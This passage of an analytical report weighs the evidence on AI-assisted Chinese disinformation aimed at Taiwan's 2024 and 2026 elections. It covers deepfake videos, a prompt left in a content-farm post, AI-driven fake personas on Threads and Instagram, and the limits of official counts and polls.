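These accounts are also less independent than they appear. IORG's short passage on AI cites Microsoft, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. IORG's comparison of deepfakes with cheapfakes may also draw on an earlier source. GMF credits the Taiwan FactCheck Center with the judgement that cheapfakes were more common than deepfakes. Six months later, IORG's Chihhao Yu made the stronger claim that cheapfakes had more impact.

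### Output and reach

Zhang gives the best count of AI-assisted output. Channels linked to Spamouflage posted at least 490 YouTube videos about the Tsai book between 4 and 10 January, about 70 a day, before YouTube suspended them all. He does not say how many of the 490 contained AI material, but he identifies some of the tools. At least one video used a talking portrait from the American company D-ID, which required a paid subscription, and another appears to come from Weta365, an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi.

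These videos could have taken little labour to make. The FactCheck Center's reporter made a complete video like these in under half an hour. At that pace, 490 different videos would take at most 245 hours, or a week for four or five people working eight hours every day. Copies would take far less time. Filming human presenters would surely have been slower, so AI probably did increase output. But Zhang does not report how many videos the network made before it had these tools, so the size of the increase is unknown. Doublethink Lab expected that AI would make production cheaper and increase its volume in the future.

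Fake accounts mentioned Lai's supposed illegitimate son nearly 20,000 times, the largest number in Zhang's analysis, and more than 13,000 of those mentions came on 12 January, the eve of the vote. Zhang states no connection between these mentions and AI. He links the accounts to a second China-based network, which spread the forged paternity test and usually posed as Indian citizens. A short text post takes much less work than a video, so the number of mentions is not directly comparable with the number of videos. Still, the operators could evidently reach a high volume by repeating a phrase.

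Audiences seem to have been small. Microsoft reported that YouTube acted on the Gou clips before they reached a significant number of users. Graphika saw little engagement from real Facebook users, even though some of the network's posts appeared among the top search results for the DPP, Lai and Hou. In *The Real AI Race*, a conference talk based on a large collection of footage, articles and social media posts, Wendiggensen (2025) concluded that AI-generated content had minimal impact because people did not engage with it.

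Wendiggensen found no significant AI disinformation campaigns from China, but Microsoft described a surge. The published summary of Wendiggensen's talk does not define "significant". If he meant output, Zhang's 490 videos count against his finding. If he meant audience, nothing in Microsoft's report contradicts him, because it gives no viewing figures for the Taiwanese material.

AI content can attract a large audience, even though engagement was low in January 2024. Zhang describes a separate China-based group of YouTube channels that used AI-made voiceovers to argue, among other things, that China was winning its technology war with the United States. The group attracted just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The channels promoting the Tsai book lasted at most a few days after they began posting about it in January, so they had little time to find an audience. YouTube's suspensions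 may explain their failure just as well as viewers' indifference does.

Wendiggensen thought local media mattered far more than AI, especially outlets that favoured Beijing-friendly parties and had been funded or set up by wealthy Taiwanese with investments in China. This fits the heavy use of Taiwanese television that IORG and Graphika both observed. However, he seems to judge the two kinds of media by different standards, discounting AI content because few people engaged with it but crediting the outlets with influence because they had millions of viewers. Many of those viewers may have chosen the channels because they already agreed with them.

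GMF describes a campaign in which posts playing on racist fears about plans to admit Indian migrant workers helped bring about a small street protest in December 2023. Doublethink Lab highlighted this as a rare case in Taiwan of online anger leading to offline action. GMF does not mention AI in its account.

### Did any of it change minds?

Microsoft concluded, under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)", that the impact of such content on audiences remained low. It cited no survey of Taiwanese voters. The phrase "little evidence these efforts have been successful in swaying opinion" appears in the accompanying blog post, but it refers to other subjects, including the Hawaii wildfires and Japanese wastewater.

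ASPI's assessment that the impact on the result was minimal is also an inference. Zhang bases it on the government's public warnings and the resilience of Taiwan's civil society, and says the effect is difficult to assess. He thinks Lai's victory suggests that China failed to swing the vote, but Lai won by 6.56 percentage points, so a campaign could have lowered his vote share by a point or two without changing the winner. Zhang thinks discontent with the DPP's domestic policies and the cost of living is a more likely reason for the loss of its legislative majority than Chinese attacks.

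Wang came closest to measuring an effect. Besides the jump in public interest in the illegitimate-child rumour, he compared people's ratings of Lai before and after the doctored film spread on 9 January. The AI-made disinformation had no significant effect on opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him more negatively afterwards. Most of them were presumably not going to vote for him anyway, so the disinformation may have deepened their hostility without changing many votes.

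Even that narrower effect is hard to attribute to the film because of the paternity test and the press coverage, as is the jump in interest. Partisans may also become more hostile to an opponent as polling day approaches. The lack of a significant overall effect does not prove that there was none, since a shift could have been too small for Wang's data to detect.

IORG's best-known evidence on public opinion is a poll about TikTok. GMF reports that more than half of Taiwan's TikTok users believed the Tsai government's pro-US position provoked China, compared with 38% of non-users. Yip (2024) reports the result more fully in *Why some Taiwanese want to boycott the viral ‘Ke Mu San’ TikTok*, with 51.8% of users and 38.8% of non-users agreeing that the government's closer relations with the United States were "provoking" China and could start a war across the Taiwan Strait.

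GMF's shorter version of the statement leaves out the war. As Yip reports it, the statement combines two beliefs, so a respondent who expected Chinese anger but no fighting had no obvious answer. Agreeing with it also does not necessarily mean agreeing with Beijing, since a voter could support closer American ties and still think them dangerous.

TikTok users made up 18.2% of those surveyed and opened the app on about 4.4 days a week, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China's TikTok users prone to support pro-Beijing narratives*. Neither Yip nor GMF gives the sample size. If IORG had surveyed 1,000 people, 182 would have been users, and the 13-point gap would have a margin of error of about eight points. The gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but its true size would be quite uncertain.

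People choose whether to use TikTok, so the gap could exist without the app changing anyone's mind. Huang Jaw-nian, an expert on media influence at National Chengchi University, told Yip that people who are more wary of China may stay off the app. Age could matter too, since most users were aged 18 to 29 or 40 to 49. The app may also have some effect. Chen Shih-min, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, looked at TikTok every day for six weeks before the vote and found that the overwhelming majority of political content portrayed Lai negatively. This may be partly because DPP politicians were largely absent, since the government bans the app on official devices. A better test would follow the same people before and after they joined TikTok, or pay a random group of users to give it up for a while.

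The poll provides even less information about AI. None of the questions reported by Yip and GMF covers whether respondents had seen AI-made content, and the interviews probably took place too early for them to have seen much of it. The figures seem to come from a survey that IORG carried out in October 2023 and published on 11 December, weeks before the videos about the Tsai book and the doctored campaign film began to spread.

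According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, IORG found a similar gap in November 2024, when 41.5% of TikTok users and 31% of non-users thought that being pro-American would lead to war with China. The statement was worded differently, so the lower percentages are not evidence that opinion had softened. Self-selection could explain this gap just as well as the first.

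## AI text, fake personas and automation since the election

In the October 2024 report where he ranked cheapfakes above deepfakes, Chihhao Yu also wrote that AI-made content, fake grassroots campaigns and automated imitation of people "could transform" foreign manipulation in its "quantity, diversity, and manufactured authenticity". This forecast is hard to disprove because he said only that it could happen and gave no date or measure. Outsiders can still look for each of the three changes, and Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026 produced some evidence.

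Language models increase quantity by letting content farms, which already publish large numbers of articles, rewrite each one many times at almost no extra cost. Diversity matters most for fake grassroots campaigns. One person writing for fifty accounts soon repeats himself, but a model can give every account its own hometown, hobbies and way of writing. Models also help manufacture authenticity, because people tend to trust an account that answers them, and software can now answer at any hour. Yu adds that AI coding tools make it easier to build the programs that run such accounts. He worries that operators could "flood" and "jam" public discussion, which would do harm even if nobody changed their mind.

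### A prompt left in a post

The clearest evidence of AI-written text is part of an AI prompt left by mistake in a post on a Chinese content farm. A team led by Austin Wang, who had earlier studied the doctored Lai film, found it in February 2026. The prompt asked for an article to be rewritten in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, kept historically accurate and limited to 500 words. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history, according to *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao 2026).

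Jao argues that the line shows an effort to reach Taiwan in particular, not just anyone who reads traditional characters. That seems right, because the prompt names its audience. The line is also good evidence that the farm used a language model for this article, since a human freelancer given the same brief would be less likely to paste it into the finished text.

The line does not show who ran the farm, how many other articles it made this way or whether anyone in Taiwan read them. The request for historical accuracy also makes it harder to call the article disinformation. Accurate material can still serve propaganda, as IORG's work on narratives assumes, but this prompt is evidence that the article took little effort to produce, not that anyone lied. The quick deletion suggests that someone was checking posts as they went up, so the process was probably not fully automated.

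Content farms did not need AI to adopt their basic tactic. Wang told the Straits Times that farms based in China publish health stories and similar material on ordinary days, then switch to Chinese political narratives when needed. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that he noticed such a shift before the 2024 elections and before those of 2022, which took place four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has presumably made the health stories cheaper to produce, and it may help mainland writers avoid the mistakes in local vocabulary that used to expose them.

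A network that Meta described in March 2026 shows that operators can do without automation. The network originated in China and criticised Taiwan's ruling party on several Facebook pages, using Taiwan-based proxy connections to hide its location. It spent about $15,000 on advertising, paid for in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Jao thinks its operators coordinated it by hand. They may have used AI for some of the writing without Meta noticing, but writing was probably never their biggest problem, because they still needed an audience and paid to reach one.

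Lack of access to AI is unlikely to explain the manual work. Jao cites OpenAI reports from February and June 2026 on covert China-linked campaigns that used ChatGPT to write content and plan strategy. Those campaigns targeted Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and policy debates in the United States.

### From one slogan to many voices

In 2025 some fake accounts were still easy to spot. Around the recall votes of July and August, which aimed to unseat pro-China lawmakers, Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the accounts repeated the sentence "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green", a reference to the DPP, in 91 posts. Anyone could have found the network by searching for that sentence, which a language model could easily have reworded for each post.

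By late 2026 researchers were reporting activity closer to what Yu had forecast. Vanderbilt University, working with Doublethink Lab, used a tool that looks for differences in tone, word choice and language patterns between human users and automated accounts. In October and November it detected traditional fake activity, AI-powered activity and a mixture of the two. The New York Times covered the research four days before the vote. Barnes (2026) writes in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, a Portuguese version of that article, that the accounts are believed to be controlled by groups aligned with the Chinese government.

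The accounts first posted about food, animals and celebrities and added politics later. Some spent months posting provocative AI-made images on Instagram, then introduced political messages on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, as the elections approached. Others appeared to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's narratives, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, said that the campaign showed considerable patience and that AI made it easier to create convincing identities.

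This is the best evidence so far for Yu's forecast about personas, but the press reports give neither the number of accounts nor the tool's error rate. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users, a sample of 10,000 genuine users would produce 100 false positives, which could easily outnumber the fake personas it correctly identified. Even correctly identifying AI text would not prove that an account is fake, because genuine Taiwanese users can also ask a chatbot to write their posts.

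People also seem to have done much of the work. The researchers use the word "cyberborgs" for accounts that combine AI-made images with material from human operators. Some accounts posted during business hours, which suggests that people were running them. In these cases a person decided what to post and when, and used AI for a face and perhaps some wording. Webindia123's account of the research includes no example of software conversing with a Taiwanese user unaided, which would be the most direct test of "manufactured authenticity".

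Vanderbilt's team began investigating after researchers discovered that GoLaxy, a China-based company, was developing AI tools for disinformation campaigns. An earlier Vanderbilt study had found GoLaxy exploring "hyper-targeted" messaging, meaning large volumes of content written for people with particular views. The 2026 investigation did not establish that anyone was using such messaging in Taiwan. GoLaxy's plans are therefore evidence of its ambitions, and citing them as a description of the election campaign would be a mistake.

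### The disputed Threads accounts

Taiwanese officials described a cruder operation. They flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, almost all less than four months old, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story. One government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 clusters of accounts with similar Chinese names and different numbers. About 74% listed China as their location.

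An official told Reuters that the accounts often posed as ordinary people interested in subjects such as fortune-telling, then criticised the government, attacked candidates and said they were too disappointed to vote. Security officials similarly told the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN that some accounts posed as DPP supporters or fortune-telling masters, and that the posts showed signs of scheduling (*抓到！中國出手介選*, 2026).

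Meta, by contrast, said that none of the accounts had posted about election-related topics and that most had no followers. Meta may have defined election topics narrowly, or the officials may have been describing a few active accounts among many inactive ones; otherwise, either Meta or the officials are wrong. A published list of the accounts and their posts would settle the question.

Doublethink Lab's findings, reported on 4 December, make it harder to dismiss Threads altogether. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts drew more than 25 million views. These may not be the accounts that the government flagged, and the total covers all of their posts, whether people or AI wrote them.

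The flagged accounts had weaknesses that better writing would not fix. Meta said its systems had already disabled many of them, and Jao notes that the company credits its focus on how accounts behave rather than on what they post. Perfect Taiwanese Mandarin does little to help an account that shares a naming pattern with about 90 others. An operator would also have to vary the names, creation dates and connections. Yu suggested that AI coding tools could help with that, but whoever made these accounts had not managed to vary them.

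### Deepfakes find an audience

The audience for AI-made video has changed most since January 2024. BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, found that a China-linked network had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP in a year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. 洪 (2026) reports in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* that the videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, with more than half of those views in the four months before the vote.

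The most widely shared deepfake put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action, and Radio Free Asia reported that a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation had confirmed the video was a deepfake. Other videos falsely claimed that President Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war. Some KMT candidates got flattering treatment, and one invented scene showed Ko Chih-en, a KMT candidate, fighting Shen in a classroom.

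Several of the videos could succeed without fooling anybody. The network showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform and in children's clothes, and former president Tsai doing a popular dance. Viewers may share such clips because they are funny. Views of these clips are evidence that mockery is popular, but they are weak evidence of whether AI can make a false event look real.

The network did not need a huge number of videos either. In a year it published about as many as Spamouflage posted about the Tsai book in one week of January 2024. YouTube removed Spamouflage's channels within days, while the newer videos had many months to gain views. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, 500 videos would average 40,000 views each. Two Tea Eggs got about as many in 2024 by recutting talk shows.

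The evidence for a Chinese link is fairly good. Some of the accounts had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of running influence operations. Accounts claiming to be in Taiwan used simplified characters, and most listed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. They were also active during office hours, though this suggests paid staff more than a particular country. The simplified characters are notable after two more years of progress in AI, since a free conversion program could have replaced them with traditional ones.

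Taiwan's government counted more videos than the journalists did. It told Meta that some 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which attracted 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, or about 1,100 per video. Reuters does not report how many of those interactions came from real Taiwanese users. The government's total may include videos the journalists counted, so adding the two totals would probably count some twice.

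### Why the official totals cannot isolate AI

The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, detected more than 2.5 million "controversial" messages from China in the first nine months of 2026. Chew reports that this was about 48% more than a year earlier. The rise fits Yu's forecast about quantity, but many other things could have caused it.

Copying could explain some of the increase. If operators post every item three times instead of twice, the total rises by 50% without any new text. Better monitoring would also raise the total, since the Bureau can only count what it collects. Facebook's share of the messages jumped to nearly 70%, and Threads' share doubled, according to SETN. Operators may have moved to those platforms, or the Bureau may have watched them more closely. The approaching local elections may also have contributed, although 2025 had recall votes.

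To estimate AI's contribution, the Bureau would have to examine a random sample from each year, separate original items from copies, and publish the proportion made with AI. The result would still be uncertain because AI text is hard to recognise.

The Bureau's figures for accounts raise a similar problem. The Taipei Times reported that the Bureau recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, 62% more than the 28,216 in 2024. But an earlier Bureau report, also covered by the Taipei Times, gave only 3,600 "abnormal" accounts for the first quarter of 2025. If "fake" and "abnormal" mean the same thing, the Bureau found accounts almost four times as fast during the rest of the year as in the first quarter. The recall campaigns might explain the increase, as might a change in what the Bureau counts.

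Taiwan has a legal procedure that could have produced a count of confirmed deepfakes. Since 2023, candidates have been able to ask the police to examine a suspicious recording, and platforms must remove a verified deepfake within two days if the candidate demands it. In *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, Lin (2026) writes that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this procedure in three years, and blames the safeguards that legislators added to protect free speech.

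### Foreign messages in local voices

IORG was studying other subjects during this period. None of the nine reports from 2026 on its publication list has AI in its title, and the latest is from October, before the vote. Four are monthly reports on the CCP, and two are about China's treatment of the 28 February incident of 1947, when government troops killed thousands of people in Taiwan. Report 136, published in April, is about the Taiwanese people whom official Chinese videos presented in late 2025 as representatives of Taiwan.

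The other two reports cover in-person exchanges. Report 140 estimates that officially supported sports exchanges between China and Taiwan involve about 100 events and 10,000 participants a year. The number of events grew by 30% in 2025. For Report 146, IORG identified at least 70 candidates in the 2026 local elections who had taken part in exchanges endorsed by the CCP. It counted 86 events since the start of 2024, involving 114 CCP officials from 17 provinces. Attending an event is not evidence that a candidate took instructions or money, and 70 is a small number in elections that fill thousands of posts, down to village and borough chiefs. But other researchers can check a named candidate's attendance at a dated event much more easily than they can check an anonymous persona.

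These subjects fit Yu's view that the main danger is foreign manipulation mixing with genuine domestic debate. When a Taiwanese commentator repeats a Chinese talking point, or a Chinese outlet repeats a Taiwanese one, the government cannot suppress the message without suppressing legitimate speech. Removing fake accounts leaves the argument in circulation. Accusations of foreign interference then become part of party politics, and people with real grievances feel the government is calling them Chinese agents.

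Police figures from 2026 give some idea of how much election disinformation is domestic. By 16 November the police had handled 251 cases and passed 145 of them (58%), involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, to judicial authorities for further investigation. Suspects at home are easier to identify than operators abroad, so these figures may understate the foreign share. Kuo Shih-chieh, a deputy head of the National Police Agency, said it was hard to determine whether the material came from China because the people behind it hide their connections.

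Yu's own forecast explains why AI could make the mixing worse. In the past, a Chinese organisation that wanted a Taiwanese voice had to recruit a Taiwanese person, like the radio host arrested in October 2024, but it can use a fake persona without recruiting anyone. A persona can also pose as a supporter of the other side, as the apparent DPP supporters in Vanderbilt's research did, and make that side look dishonest or extreme.

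A dispute in October shows how this might work. Facebook fan pages filled with posters praising Shen's "Yang wave", a pun on his name. Hou Han-ting, a Taipei councillor from the small New Party, suggested that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Chew presents the posters as a possible case of fake support but doesn't establish who made them. Either way, they gave Shen's opponents a reason to dismiss his real supporters. Later that month, a fake film poster showed his KMT rival, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating opponents. Chiang's office went to the police and denied making it.

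Fake personas still lack the reputation and established audience that make Taiwanese politicians and commentators useful to Beijing. A persona's operators may spend months posting pictures of food to gain a few followers. For now, AI personas seem more likely to add to the people IORG tracks than to replace them.

Newly generated posts could do more damage to the evidence, because IORG's footage matching does not work on them. The use of AI is not itself a sign of foreign origin, either. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests* (2026) describes cute AI images that people used for partisan attacks during Taiwan's domestic protests. An official who treated such images as proof of Chinese involvement would be making the kind of unsupported accusation that Yu warns against.
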